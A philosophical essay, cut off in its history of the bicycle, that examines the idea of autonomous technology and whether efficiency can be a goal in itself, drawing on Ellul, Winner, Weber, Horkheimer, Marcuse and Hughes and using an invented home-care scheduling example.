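# Autonomous technology and the critique of efficiency as a sole goal

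## What does it mean to call technology autonomous?

Autonomous technology is the idea that technology has slipped out of human control and follows a course of its own. Philosophers, sociologists, novelists and political activists have put forward versions of it since the early nineteenth century. In its most developed form, the idea is that the people who design, manage and administer things choose whichever method is most efficient, that this habit has spread from factories into nearly every part of life, and that nobody any longer decides what the whole arrangement is for. Critics who argue this way usually add that people come to feel alienated from their work and surroundings. Their standard evidence is nuclear weapons and industry's damage to the natural world.

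### From Carlyle to Winner

An early statement comes from the Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle's *Signs of the Times* (*Edinburgh Review*, 1829). He called his period the "Mechanical Age" and said it practised the art of fitting means to ends. Some of his examples are literal machines, such as looms that put weavers out of work, steamships and an apparatus for hatching chickens. He was grateful that the same labour could now feed, clothe and house people better, but it troubled him that the mechanical habit had spread to matters that involve no machinery. He complained that anyone with a truth to tell must first call a public meeting, appoint a committee and eat a public dinner. People had grown "mechanical in head and in heart", he wrote, and looked to institutions for what they should have sought in themselves.

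More than a century later, the German writer Friedrich Georg Jünger (1946) turned this unease into an accusation in *The Failure of Technology*, written in 1939. He argued that the technician aims only at technical perfection, while everyone else is reduced to performing a function, a charge summed up in the English edition's subtitle, *Perfection Without Purpose*. Jünger came from the nationalist right, but he thought the choice between capitalist and socialist machinery was an illusion, because technology was a force in its own right whoever owned it. The philosopher Karl Jaspers objected that Jünger had mistaken his own era's reaction to war for a necessity rooted in technology. The French sociologist and theologian Jacques Ellul then gave the idea its fullest statement in *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* (1954), which appeared in English in 1964 as *The Technological Society*. The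 American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) started from Ellul's book in *Autonomous Technology*, though he found its formulations "idiosyncratic and often flawed". He looked for the rational core of a family of claims that he admitted sound bizarre.

### Technique is wider than machinery

Ellul's argument rests on a special use of the word technique. He defined it as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at" that have "absolute efficiency (for a given stage of development)", and he applied the definition to "every field of human activity". It covers methods of all kinds, including a workshop's shift timetable as well as the use of its lathe. Because the methods must be rational, it excludes whatever people do only because their parents did it. Efficiency is the ratio of a counted output to a counted input, such as the number of forms a clerk processes in an hour. It doesn't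 measure whether the forms make anyone better off. "Absolute" efficiency is only the best ratio that anyone can achieve at the time.

This definition covers offices and schools. Carlyle's examples include the schools of Joseph Lancaster, where older pupils drilled younger ones so that a single master could take a very large class. Carlyle thought teaching had once meant studying each child's aptitudes and constantly varying the method, but had become a business that anyone of ordinary ability could conduct wholesale. These schools meet Ellul's definition even without machines, because someone has worked out a procedure and compared its yield with its cost. *The Technological System*, a chapter in a scholarly study of Ellul, divides the concept into physical technologies, organisational practices, and a mindset that puts calculability, predictability and control first. This mindset is what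 Carlyle meant by "head".

Ellul's critics complained that his term "technique" was so broad that it no longer matched what anyone means by technology. Winner disagreed because ordinary usage had already broadened in the same way. A 1909 Webster's dictionary defined "technology" as "industrial science". By 1961 the definition covered all the means by which a people provides itself with material goods, and Winner found even that too narrow for the way people were talking. For his own purposes he divided technology into apparatus (tools, machines, weapons), technique in a narrower sense (skills, procedures, routines), organisation (factories, armies, bureaucracies) and networks, which join people and apparatus over long distances. Ellul's "technique" covers all four. But if the term is broad enough to include every efficient method by definition, it is no discovery that technique is efficient,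 and any claim about what efficiency has done to the world needs evidence about the methods people actually adopted.

### What Winner's label covers

Winner uses "autonomous technology" as a general label for every view on which technology is "somehow out of control by human agency". These views all claim that technology now governs its own course, speed and destination, although one would expect people's considered purposes to govern them. He takes the word "autonomous" from moral philosophy. For Immanuel Kant, a will is autonomous when it follows laws it gives itself, and heteronomous when it follows laws imposed from outside. A tool should be entirely heteronomous, governed by the will of the person using it. To call technology autonomous is to claim that its users' will no longer governs it. Ellul thought that people lose as much independence as technique gains.

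The label "autonomous" covers three different perceptions of technology. In the first, an expanding scientific technology gradually transforms the human world and absorbs it. In the second, large technical systems, such as Winner's examples of weapons systems, motorways and power networks, appear to run and grow by themselves, beyond anyone's power to intervene. In the third, individuals feel tiny beside an apparatus they must use in order to live. A person can have one of these perceptions without the others. A commuter who cannot hold a job without a car is in the third position, even if the country's parliament freely decided where every road should go. Evidence that people depend on a system therefore does not show that the system grows by itself.

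Winner argues that such reports challenge three common-sense beliefs: that people know best what they have made, that they keep firm control of it, and that it is a neutral instrument whose good or harm depends on how it is used. He disputes the first by pointing out that specialists understand only their own segment and that most people are helpless when a device breaks down. This is true but gives his argument little support, because a driver who cannot repair an engine can still steer, and a society of specialists may jointly know what no member knows alone.

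Winner also supports his case about control by describing networks so intricate that engineers had to add another layer of technology just to coordinate what was already running. He cites Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary of the Vietnam years, as a manager who discovered that his vast technical systems could not do their basic work, such as winning a war. But a system's failure to do its job does not by itself show that it is autonomous. On neutrality, Winner asks whether anyone would call the technologies of the industrial age neutral towards the highest ideals of medieval society. They made some ways of life easy and others nearly impossible, whatever their users intended. That seems right, but people may still have chosen those technologies. All of this evidence is observation and testimony. Winner does not measure how often control fails, or compare the cases where it fails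 with those where it holds.

### No machine needs a will

None of the three perceptions requires a machine to want anything. The political theorist George Kateb scoffed at the notion that machines would develop "a volition of their own" and make servants of their makers. That is a fair objection to some film plots, but Winner treats the living machine as a symbol. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", people live underground, depend completely on a Machine that feeds, houses and connects them, and can no longer imagine anything else. Winner says the Machine's apparent life is the people's own. They have handed their powers of moving, working and thinking over to devices and procedures, and they experience the result as foreign.

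Karl Marx had used similar imagery to describe factories, with a "mechanical monster" and workers as its living appendages. Winner credits him with the first coherent theory of autonomous technology, but qualifies this because Marx thought the power workers lost passed to the capitalist who owned the machinery. The capitalist used that power for his own advantage, and a revolution could return it to the workers. Ellul and the philosopher Herbert Marcuse disagree with Marx about how much control the owner has. As Winner reads them, an elite may enjoy a privileged place in the system, but any other elite in the same place would have to follow the same course. Their disagreement with Marx is about whether the people at the top could act differently, and it does not depend on whether machines can run without human operators.

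Seymour Melman, a critic of the American military economy, thought the idea of autonomous technology was politically self-defeating. Men may be captives, he wrote, "but only of other men", and people who blame the weapons stop looking for the officials who order them. The case of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, supports this objection. At Nuremberg and again in his memoirs, Speer offered runaway technology as a partial excuse for the regime's crimes. Winner rejects the excuse, and he grants that objections like Melman's make a great deal of sense and that ideas of this kind have sometimes been associated with fascism. But he argues that the usual discussion of who holds power leaves something out, and he remarks that he never met a bureaucrat or an expert who did not complain of having no real power. This is thin evidence, since officials have an obvious motive to say so, and Speer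 had an especially strong one. Better evidence would be cases in which people with authority tried to change course and could not.

### The argument in five steps

Put in order, the case that runs from Jünger through Ellul comes to this:

1. Efficiency ranks means. It cannot supply an end.
2. Modern technical development selects for efficiency alone.
3. The selection goes on whatever anyone intends.
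4. So technology comes to serve no end that people hold.
5. So people and nature count in it only as inputs.

Step 1 is a conceptual claim, so one can dispute it only by disputing what efficiency is. A haulier can use fuel consumption per kilometre to decide which lorry to buy but not where to send it, and no discovery about lorries could change that. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning, which finds the means without examining the end, instrumental reason.

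Steps 2 and 3 are bold empirical claims. Because step 2 includes the word "alone", it is contradicted by every case in which people accepted a worse ratio of output to input for safety, beauty or prestige, or out of habit. Defenders cannot rely on Ellul's definition here, because the claim has to hold for the technologies people actually built, including those that were not the most efficient available. Step 3, that intentions make no difference, needs a mechanism. Technological determinism, the view that technology follows a largely fixed path and shapes society more than society shapes it, is one attempt to provide it.

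Step 4 does not follow from the first three steps. A process that isn't directed at people's ends may still serve them. Bakers who cut the cost of a loaf purely to raise their profits still feed the town, and Carlyle's concession about food, clothing and housing is a similar example for a whole country. To reach step 4, a critic must add that the outputs people count no longer match the things people want. Whether that is true is a question of fact, and the answer may well differ from one technology to the next.

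Step 5 is partly conceptual and partly factual. An efficiency ratio compares outputs with inputs and leaves out whatever nobody has counted as either. A worker's hours and a river's water normally count as inputs, if they are counted at all. The factual question is whether the people who run factories and ministries then treat workers and rivers as nothing more than inputs. Law, custom and conscience may all keep them from doing so. Step 5 can also be true where step 4 is false, since the bread may be cheap and good while the bakers are wretched.

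A recent reply by Zimmerman (2026), a start-up founder and investor writing in *Palladium Magazine*, targets the wrong step of the argument. He treats the present fear of artificial intelligence as the latest form of a very old one, which he traces from Greek myth to Carlyle, Ellul and the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. Drawing on Aristotle, he replies that craft contains no purpose of its own, so its purpose must come from us, and we can choose a better one. But Ellul's side already holds that ends have to come from people (step 1). Their complaint is that people have stopped supplying them, or that it no longer matters when they do. Zimmerman partly concedes this, accepting that technologies build on one another by an internal logic and that people rarely leave them unused. He also stresses how much of the history of technology depended on chance, which is evidence against a fixed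 path but doesn't show that anyone controls the path. His closing claim that we can always build a new machine to replace one that has made cogs of us assumes the freedom in dispute.

### Three explanations of the harm

Even if the critics are right that something has gone wrong, efficiency may not be the cause. The simplest explanation, and the one closest to Jünger and Ellul, is that efficiency itself does the harm. On this view, people damage an activity whenever they judge it by its yield, however carefully they define the yield.

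A different explanation is that people work from an incomplete measure. Winner describes how administrators manage a large system by giving a human end an operational definition, which restates the end in terms the system can handle. He observes that the restatement often loses something crucial and adds something odd, usually because the technique in use requires it. On this account, efficiency is harmless as long as the measure leaves out nothing important.

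The remaining explanation is competition, which puts those who hold back at a disadvantage. Winner quotes the physicist Werner Heisenberg, who thought that joining science to industry had given a "strong preponderance" to the nations that did it, so that nations with no leaning that way had to do it as well. Heisenberg compared the whole development to a biological process beyond human control, but the mechanism he describes is more ordinary. Each nation acts on purpose but cannot stop alone. Competition would also explain why selection should continue when many of those taking part dislike the result, which step 3 leaves unexplained.

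A hypothetical school that drops its music lessons to raise its examination results shows how the three explanations differ. If the problem is a bad measure, adding music to the examination should restore good lessons. If the problem is competition, the head teacher may know what the results leave out, but may have cut music because neighbouring schools did and parents choose by the published scores. An agreement among the schools would then help, but better judgement by one head would not. If the problem is efficiency itself, adding music to the examination will bring it back as another subject to drill, and the children will pass it without caring for it. The explanations can also combine, since a school that competes on a bad measure will find it harder to abandon than a school that merely adopted it by mistake.

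## Can efficiency be an aim in itself?

Efficiency is a ratio of output to input, so nobody can calculate it without first deciding what to count, and choosing an output means taking a view of what the activity is for. In an invented example from home care, a carer works six hours a day, and all her clients live in one building, so she loses no time travelling. She used to make 8 visits of 45 minutes, but her agency now has her make 12 visits of 30 minutes. Under the old schedule, 7 of her 8 clients felt listened to. Under the new one, 6 of the 12 do.

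| What the agency counts | 8 visits of 45 minutes | 12 visits of 30 minutes | Change in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 8 | 12 | up 50% |
| Minutes of contact | 360 | 360 | none |
| Clients who felt listened to | 7 | 6 | down about 14% |

The input is six hours in every row, and all three results are correct. Which result matters depends on what home care is for, and arithmetic can't determine that. A manager who reports a 50% gain has decided, perhaps without noticing, that the purpose of care is to complete visits.

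The choice of input matters just as much. The agency counts the carer's hours because it pays for them. Suppose relatives make up the quarter of an hour that each of the eight original clients lost. If the agency counted those two extra hours of work a day, its gain in visits per hour would shrink from 50% to 12.5%.

Step 1 of the argument, that efficiency ranks means and cannot supply an end, is true and could be stronger. Nobody can even rank the two schedules until somebody supplies an end, so efficiency can't literally be anyone's only goal. A hobbyist may love efficiency for its own sake and tune an engine he never drives anywhere, but he has still chosen to reduce fuel use rather than weight or noise. The critics can reasonably mean instead that people settle on one measure, treat it as the purpose, and never ask again why they chose it. This claim is about habits and institutions,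 and it may be true in some places and false in others.

### Weber on means and values

The German sociologist Max Weber (1947) had already separated technique from purpose in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, a posthumous English translation. He used "technique" almost as broadly as Ellul later did, applying it to prayer, lovemaking and reaching legal decisions. A technical question arises when someone accepts an end without question but doubts which means would achieve it most efficiently. The end can be worthless. Weber wrote that someone could use the most modern methods to manufacture ordinary air and nobody could fault the technique, although there would normally be no demand for the product.

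Weber also distinguished two kinds of rational action. An action is value-rational (*wertrational*) when a person does it because she believes it is right, beautiful or holy in itself, whatever the consequences. It is instrumentally rational (*zweckrational*) when she weighs the end, the means and the side effects together. A carer who stays late because she believes it is wrong to leave a frightened old man alone is acting value-rationally. If she stays because he would otherwise probably fall and need a longer visit tomorrow, she is acting instrumentally. Weber thought that anyone who judges by consequences will find an absolute value irrational, and will find it more irrational the more unconditionally someone holds it. This helps explain why an appeal to dignity can sound foolish in a budget meeting.

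Weber's *zweckrational* person compares ends with one another as well as calculating means, so people who cite him for the view that modern reason only calculates means have simplified him. She may choose between ends according to her values and calculate only the means, or she may take her wants as given and satisfy the most urgent ones first. Weber called action with no relation to fundamental values "essentially only a limiting case".

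Weber used another pair of terms for whole economies. An economy is formally rational to the extent that people can and do express the provision for needs in numbers. It is substantively rational to the extent that it provides adequately for some group of people, according to the ultimate values of whoever is judging. A home-care agency, for example, can keep faultless accounts and look after its clients badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Weber describes his fear that formal rationality was growing at the expense of substantive rationality, and it treats this contrast as the same as the one between means and values. The two contrasts are better kept separate, because a person can reason carefully about ends in an economy whose accounts leave most of those ends out.

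Weber's view of history bears on step 2, the claim that modern technical development selects for efficiency alone. He thought that the pursuit of profit had been the main influence on modern technology, but that impractical dreamers, other-worldly interests and artistic problems had also shaped it. If he was right, the word "alone" is wrong. However, his view is a scholarly judgement, since he did not count cases.

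The most profitable choice can also differ from the most technically efficient one. Weber imagined an engineer choosing between iron and platinum for part of a machine. If the question were purely technical and enough of both metals were available, the engineer would consider only which gives the better result for the labour and other resources it takes. Once he considers platinum's scarcity and its other possible uses, the question becomes economic, and the answer may change. If firms chose the cheaper part, technology would develop through selection for profit, and some machines would be technically second-best.

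### Can reason judge an end?

Weber declined to say which ultimate values were right. The philosopher Max Horkheimer (1947), in *Eclipse of Reason*, treated this as a symptom of a general decline. He had directed the Institute of Social Research in Frankfurt until the Nazis closed it, and he based the book on lectures he gave in New York in 1944.

Horkheimer distinguished subjective from objective reason. In subjective reason, people fit procedures to purposes they more or less take for granted. If they consider a purpose at all, they consider only whether it serves their own interest or their group's, and ultimately survival. Objective reason is the older idea that the world has a rational order in which human aims have their place. Horkheimer found this idea in Plato, Aristotle, the medieval scholastics and the German idealists. On this view, a life is reasonable to the degree that it fits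 that order, so an aim can be reasonable or unreasonable in itself.

Horkheimer thought that Western thinking had moved over several centuries from the objective idea of reason to the subjective one, and that the loss had practical consequences. If reason only serves interests, people can argue rationally about which of two aims is better only when both are means to some further aim. Saying that justice is better than injustice then becomes as empty as saying that red is more beautiful than blue. In his political example, a powerful group finds it useful to abolish majority rule, and the only reasoned objection anyone could offer is that the plan might damage the group's own interests.

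It is hard to know what should replace subjective reason. Horkheimer conceded that the old doctrines of the highest good sound mythological to modern people, and that the critical thinking that undermined them had also dispelled superstition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Horkheimer* entry reports a common objection, most famously made by the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, that if reason as such has become an instrument of domination, the critic has nothing left to criticise it with.

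I don't think anyone needs a rational order of the universe to argue about home care.

Managers, carers and clients can ask whether being listened to matters, compare it with other things they care about, and notice when a target has stopped serving its purpose. This is reasoning about ends, and it is close to what Weber's *zweckrational* person does. It may never prove to a would-be dictator that he is wrong. But Horkheimer's argument shows at most that ultimate ends lack a proof, and people can examine their purposes without one, whether or not a particular agency ever does.

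According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Horkheimer in the 1930s traced suffering to a failure of coordination under capitalism, in which people look after their own property and nobody looks after the whole. He thought a more rational society, with a planned economy, could cure it. By the 1940s he was blaming rationality itself. His explanation had shifted from one close to competition to one close to efficiency as such, and the failure of his political hopes in between is not evidence for the later explanation.

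### Who chooses what to count

Herbert Marcuse, Horkheimer's associate, was more interested in who sets the standard. In *Some Social Implications of Modern Technology* (1941), according to an editorial note to the essay, he still regarded technique itself as politically neutral and thought that democratic reform could put even bureaucratic methods to good use. By *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) he was much gloomier. He still believed that mechanisation could free people from the alien needs that work imposes on them, and that even central control of production would be compatible with individual freedom if production served vital needs. But he argued that in practice the productive apparatus imposes its requirements for defence and expansion on people's working hours and free time.

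On this account, whoever runs the apparatus decides what counts as rational, so a sensible employee meets its targets and a sensible customer wants what it sells. In the home-care agency, a carer who stays for 45 minutes is slow by a standard she did not help choose. Marcuse adds that public and private managements create the need to buy whatever they must sell at a profit. People put up with this because they live better than before. His book's introduction describes a society that controls its members with "Technology rather than Terror", through efficiency and a rising standard of living.

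The claim about targets is plainly true of many workplaces. The claim about wants is harder to test, because Marcuse can treat contentment as a product of manipulation and discontent as a sign that the manipulation has failed. His view also sits uneasily with his statement that partial nationalisation, or a larger share for workers in management and profit, would not by themselves end the domination. If a change of managers would leave the standard unchanged, then the managers' choice does not fully explain it, and something else, perhaps competition, must hold it in place.

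### When is there enough?

A bad count does limited harm if nobody pursues it very far. The word "unbounded" matters in the complaint about efficiency because the harm grows when the aim has no stopping point. A manager who wants as many visits per hour as possible has a reason to go from 12 visits to 24 visits of fifteen minutes, then to 36 of ten minutes, and eventually to 360 of one minute. At every stage she gives up more of what the count omits, such as conversation, but her aim gives her no reason to stop.

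She would stop at 9 visits if she also required each visit to last at least 40 minutes. She would stop at 8 if the agency had 8 clients and she wanted each to have adequate care. The economist Herbert Simon called this second approach satisficing, which means choosing the first option found that is good enough. Both approaches add a purpose that the count of visits lacks. But a limit protects only what someone has thought to specify, so a carer could still spend all 40 minutes filling in forms.

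Weber drew a similar contrast between running a household and making a profit. A household manages its resources to meet a given set of needs. A profit-making enterprise compares its capital at the start and end of each period and tries to increase it, and no particular sum completes the task. Weber didn't regard the household as more primitive, and he noted that one peasant family could do both at once. He also observed that large estates that used little money, and whose everyday wants had not expanded, tended to spend their surpluses on art.

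An activity can be worthwhile even if it never ends. Weber did not find it obvious why anyone should devote himself to science, in which the work never ends and every achievement is bound to become obsolete. Medicine never ends either, but each patient who recovers is a result in its own right. An endless activity is more worrying when every gain is valuable only as a means to the next. *Why Do We Build (Intelligent) Systems?* gives the example of free time. Efficient work leaves people with spare hours, but if they try to make those hours efficient too, by packing a holiday with as many activities as possible, it becomes hard to say what the time was saved for.

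The historian Robert Skidelsky (2023) starts *The Machine Age* from the economist John Maynard Keynes's 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren", which predicted that people would eventually need to work only three hours a day. On Skidelsky's reading, Keynes valued efficient production only as a means to the good life. Once machines had met their material needs, people would be free to live well, although Keynes did not promise that they would choose to.

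Incomes rose as expected, but working hours fell much less than expected. Skidelsky reports that average real income per head in rich countries has risen about fivefold since 1930, while full-time hours have fallen only from about 50 a week to 40. If those hours are typical and the share of people in work has stayed the same, an hour's work now yields about six times as much as it did in 1930, and a person could earn the average income of that year in roughly eight hours a week.

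Skidelsky thinks Keynes made three mistakes. He overlooked how far wants can outgrow needs, partly through sellers' encouragement. He treated work only as a burden, when it is also a condition of a meaningful life. And he assumed that everyone would share the gains. The figures cannot show which mistake mattered most, and they would look much the same if people had freely chosen cars, better medicine and larger homes over long weekends. The economists' defence of efficiency starts from that possibility.

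### The economists' reply

One economic definition of efficiency avoids the agency's mistake. An arrangement is Pareto efficient, a term named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, if nobody can become better off, by their own preferences, without somebody else becoming worse off. People's preferences, whatever they are, decide what counts as an output. If clients would rather have a longer visit than a printed newsletter, and the agency could make the exchange without making anyone else worse off, then continuing to print the newsletter is inefficient. A village is not inefficient for taking long siestas if its people like them.

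This definition of efficiency already includes the ends people hold, so the complaint that efficiency serves none of those ends makes no sense. The definition also doesn't require endless production of any one thing. When people have plenty of visits, they will value one more visit less than something else, and an efficient agency will put its resources into that instead.

Economists can also point out that whatever a better method saves is available for any purpose, including those that critics of efficiency care about. Weber similarly treats the cost of using a thing as the other wants it could have satisfied. If an agency loses two hours a day to duplicate paperwork, its carers can't spend those hours talking to people, so anyone who values conversation has as much reason to dislike waste as a shareholder has. Economists can argue this without telling anyone how to live, whereas Marcuse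 has to separate people's real needs from the ones the system has given them, and he may be no better placed to do that than the people themselves.

This is a strong reply, and it refutes the general claim that pursuing efficiency always does harm. It does not refute the narrower claim that some of the time and effort people could save is part of what they want. A friend who got through a visit in half the time would not have saved anything, and Skidelsky's point about the value of work is similar. An economist can rightly answer that such time should count as an output as well as an input, but this means the original measure was incomplete, and somebody still has to notice the omission and correct it.

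### Shaped preferences, unequal purses and missing prices

The definition takes people's existing preferences as given. After a few years of short visits, clients may stop expecting conversation and say that they are satisfied. Philosophers call preferences adaptive when they shrink to fit the available options. A related idea is Winner's reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they already have. If a system helped produce the wants it satisfies, satisfying them is weak evidence that it serves people well.

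All preferences come from somewhere, including a taste for music acquired at school, so influence alone cannot make a preference suspect. A fairer test is whether people would keep a preference after trying the alternative and learning how they came to have it. The agency could offer its clients a month of 45-minute visits and ask them again. Marcuse's claim about created needs would be more convincing if such evidence supported it.

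Pareto efficiency also does not determine who should get what. Moving from 8 visits to 12 helps four people who previously had no care but takes a quarter of an hour from each of the other eight, and moving back does the reverse. If all twelve want as much time as they can get, either move makes someone worse off, so both schedules can be efficient and the definition gives no reason to prefer either. Economists often ask instead whether the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers, but the winners can pass that test even if they never do.

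Markets also favor the wants of people who can pay more. Weber noted that an enterprise's chances of profit depend on its customers' purchasing power. A poor client may want company more than a rich client wants a second weekly visit, yet have less effect on the schedule. Skidelsky notes that no automatic mechanism spreads the gains from efficiency to everyone. Even a public service can serve the wrong people, as when a hospital discharges patients early to protect its performance figures. *Why Do We Build (Intelligent) Systems?* argues that such a hospital is certainly not efficient for its patients.

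The remaining gap concerns goods without a price. In economic theory, competitive markets reach a Pareto-efficient result only under demanding conditions, one of which is that everything people care about has a market. But nobody sells being listened to separately from a home-care visit, and a factory pays nothing for polluting a river unless a law requires it to. Economists have proposed many remedies for this problem. A council that buys home care could base part of its payment on what clients report, although clients who depend on a carer may be reluctant to criticise her. Without some such measure, the council pays for visits whether or not the carer listens.

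Step 2 is more believable if it describes this situation. Modern technical development would then favour methods that produce more of what somebody pays for or commands, at less cost to whoever chooses them. This version leaves room for Weber's dreamers and artists, and historians can check it against the methods people adopted. It does not explain why a council that knows what its measure omits might keep using that measure.

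## How can technology follow its own course when people make the decisions?

Step 3 is the claim that selection for efficiency goes on whatever anyone intends. A council illustrates this on a small scale when it renews a home-care contract that it knows leaves out conversation. People can still make decisions if the claim is true, and Winner himself offers to agree with any reader who sends him a list of truly voluntary changes. But the claim needs a reason why people with different aims would keep making the same decision.

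### Ellul's one best way

In *The Technological Society*, Ellul (1954) listed several characteristics of modern technique meant to explain its growth. One of these, which he called automatism, concerns choice. He thought that once people have measured the rival methods and found one plainly more efficient, they have nothing left to decide. His example, reproduced in No Tech Magazine's *Characteristics of Modern Technique (1)* (2010), is a surgical operation that used to be impossible but, once surgeons can perform it, "is not an object of choice". Elsewhere he called the human being "a device for recording effects and results".

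Surgery is a poor example of technology following its own course, because patients decline operations that surgeons can perform, and health services refuse to pay for some of them. Which treatment is most efficient also depends on what someone chooses to count, as it does in home care.

Automatism is more plausible for simple tools. Ellul says that any normal person can see that one axe is better than another, but that people can't easily tell which magical methods work. If a ritual fails, they usually blame the magician and keep the ritual, so magic doesn't improve as tools do. But much of what Ellul counts as technique is also hard to judge. When a teaching method or a management scheme disappoints, its supporters can always blame the teacher or the manager. Automatic choice can't explain why such methods spread, because nobody has clearly established which is best.

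Ellul's own history also includes a society that refused further technical development. Greek technology advanced rapidly in the fifth century BC and then stopped abruptly. He thought the Greeks could have worked out the practical uses of their science but didn't want to, because they despised manual labour, which they left to slaves, and valued contemplation above material comfort. If he is right, something in modern life must have removed an option that the Greeks had. Automatism doesn't explain this change, since the Greeks could compare axes too.

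Self-augmentation, another of Ellul's characteristics of technology, means that each new method helps people produce more methods. Ten methods can combine in 45 pairs and twenty in 190, so the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of methods. The problems that technology causes also create demand for new methods. Cars brought traffic jams and smog, and engineers responded with traffic signals and catalytic converters. But most possible combinations are useless, and someone has to pay to try the others.

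Ellul also argued that technique spreads into all countries and all activities. He observed that when a civilisation dies, its heirs keep its tools and ways of building but lose its rites. This suggests that tools are easy to copy, but that alone doesn't give people a reason to copy them. According to The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society*, the Jesuit scholar Walter Ong agreed with much of an essay by Ellul but complained that "he makes technology a Frankenstein's monster". The complaint is fair wherever Ellul describes a pattern of growth but leaves out the people whose reasons would produce it.

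### Devices that need other devices

Ellul's remaining idea about growth is that techniques necessarily link together. Winner developed it into what he calls the technological imperative, the claim that a technology works only if people rearrange its surroundings to suit it. His example, drawn from the historian David Landes, is the industrial revolution. Textile machinery raised the demand for steam engines and coal. The engines and machines needed iron, and making iron took more coal. The need to move all these goods created a market for railways and steamships, which needed yet more iron and coal.

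A technology can require organisation as well as hardware. The American historian Leo Marx (2010), in *Technology*, lists what a railway required besides locomotives: track, bridges, signals, a corporation with a great deal of capital, trained crews working day and night, standard gauges and a national system of time zones. Few of the people who wanted faster travel probably wanted to change how they told the time.

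Winner's imperative is conditional, in that if people want a result and have chosen a technology to achieve it, they must also supply whatever the technology requires, or they won't get the result. He compares this choice to having a child, which commits the parents to many other decisions they cannot foresee. Countries that industrialise late may even have to meet the requirements before they get the technology, by reforming schools and offices to suit factories they haven't yet built.

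This explains well why one decision leads to many, but not why the original decision was made. A requirement can also usually be met in more than one way. A town that depends on cars needs roads, but not necessarily a motorway through the centre. A city short of electricity can build a power station or insulate its houses. Winner's point is strongest where people have forgotten these alternatives.

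He thinks they often do forget, through reverse adaptation, in which people change their ends to fit their means. Speed-reading courses teach people to value words per minute, though the value of reading may lie in stopping to think. American college entrance tests that a computer could score did not measure writing, and an official of the testing organisation said teachers had warned that schools would therefore stop requiring it.

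Winner's boldest examples are large organisations. After the Moon landings, the American space agency NASA proposed a shuttle, new aircraft and trips to the planets. Winner thought the underlying argument was always that the country should not break up such a capable team. Companies can buy their suppliers to escape the market, lobby the officials who regulate them, and advertise to create demand for what they are equipped to make. He suggests that if a society considers an organisation important enough, it will support whatever new purpose the organisation needs to survive.

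Technology often doesn't follow its own course. Congress ended funding for the American supersonic airliner, one of Winner's own examples, in 1971. NASA's share of federal spending fell from more than 4% in the mid-1960s to about 1% a decade later. Engineers, contractors and the cities that employed them had strong reasons to invent new missions, but they lost much of the argument. Reverse adaptation describes a real pressure on public decisions, but Winner doesn't show how often it prevails.

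### Momentum in electric power

The historian Thomas Hughes made a more modest claim in *Networks of Power* (1983), his study of electrification. As Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains, he thought that the course of technology depends on social pressures and on what the materials and science allow, so neither technology itself nor inventors alone drive it. But a large system gains momentum as people invest money, skills and careers in it. An engineer with twenty years' experience of turbines, a bank that has lent money to the power company and a professor who teaches turbine design all have reasons to want the next power station to resemble the last, whether or not they care about efficiency in general.

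Power companies also had a technical reason to grow. *Momentum*, an essay on Hughes's concept, points out that efficient supply depends on serving a wide area where demand peaks at different times. Suppose a factory district needs 100 megawatts by day and 20 in the evening, while a residential district needs 30 by day and 90 in the evening. Two separate companies must build 190 megawatts of capacity in total. One company serving both districts needs only 130, almost a third less, because their combined demand peaks during the day at 100 plus 30. Connecting a third district can often save more capacity.

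Even so, Hughes rejected the picture of technology as a juggernaut. The introduction to *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an interview in American Heritage, recalls his finding that nervous small-town councils in Victorian England held up electrification for many years. The system can also change course later. Hirsh and Sovacool's *Technological Systems and Momentum Change* describes how the American electricity industry, once considered staid and secure, changed massively over three decades.

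Momentum therefore explains why a technology is slow to change course better than it explains why its course would be inevitable. Changing course becomes easier when plants wear out, loans fall due or engineers retire. A young system has little momentum, so the concept cannot explain why people built it.

### Who decides?

Leo Marx thought the whole discussion rested on a misleading noun. "Technology" in its broad modern sense began to catch on in America only around 1900 and became popular in the 1930s. By then people needed a word for things like the railway, in which the machine was a small part of a large business. The new word was so vague that they began to treat it as the name of a thing with powers of its own, a mistake philosophers call reification.

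His example is the common statement that the cotton-picking machine transformed Southern agriculture and set off the migration of black farm workers to northern cities. The statement makes a machine the subject and leaves out the landowners who bought it and the social order in which they employed those workers. "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen", he concluded. Most technologies are private property, so their owners, along with corporate managers and officials, make the vital decisions about their use. In *Democratic Rationalization*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg gives a similar list of decision-makers and adds the professional associations of doctors and engineers. He thinks these groups have more influence over cities, housing and working life than all the institutions of government together.

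People still describe technology as if it acted on its own. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* discusses a 2025 video lecture by Senator Bernie Sanders titled "AI could wipe out the working class". Following Leo Marx's advice, one would say instead that employers could use AI to replace workers. This wording is better because workers can see from it whom to argue with.

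Pointing out that owners made the decisions leaves open whether they could afford to decide otherwise. Leo Marx himself quotes the historian Alan Trachtenberg, who traced industrial change to "the economic necessities perceived by its owners". If the necessities were real, naming the owners doesn't refute step 3. A landowner who kept paying hand-pickers while his neighbours harvested more cheaply by machine would still have had to sell his cotton at their price.

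One way to test how much it matters who makes the decisions is to look at what happens when those people change. The Soviet Union abolished private ownership of industry and still built dams, steelworks and assembly lines. In 1931 Stalin told factory managers that the country was fifty to a hundred years behind the advanced nations and must catch up in ten years or be crushed. He had an obvious motive for claiming that this was necessary, and nothing forced him to industrialise as brutally as he did. But Germany invaded ten years later, and the Soviet government would probably not have survived without heavy industry.

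### The bicycle

The best-known evidence that technology does not follow a fixed path is the history of the bicycle, as told by Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, the sociologists who founded the social construction of technology approach. In the 1870s the fashionable bicycle had a huge front wheel with the pedals attached directly to it. The larger the wheel, the farther each turn of the pedals carried the rider. Athletic young men admired the machine because it was fast and dangerous. It was a bad bicycle for the many women who could not ride it in the clothes that convention required, and for older men who feared being thrown over the handlebars.

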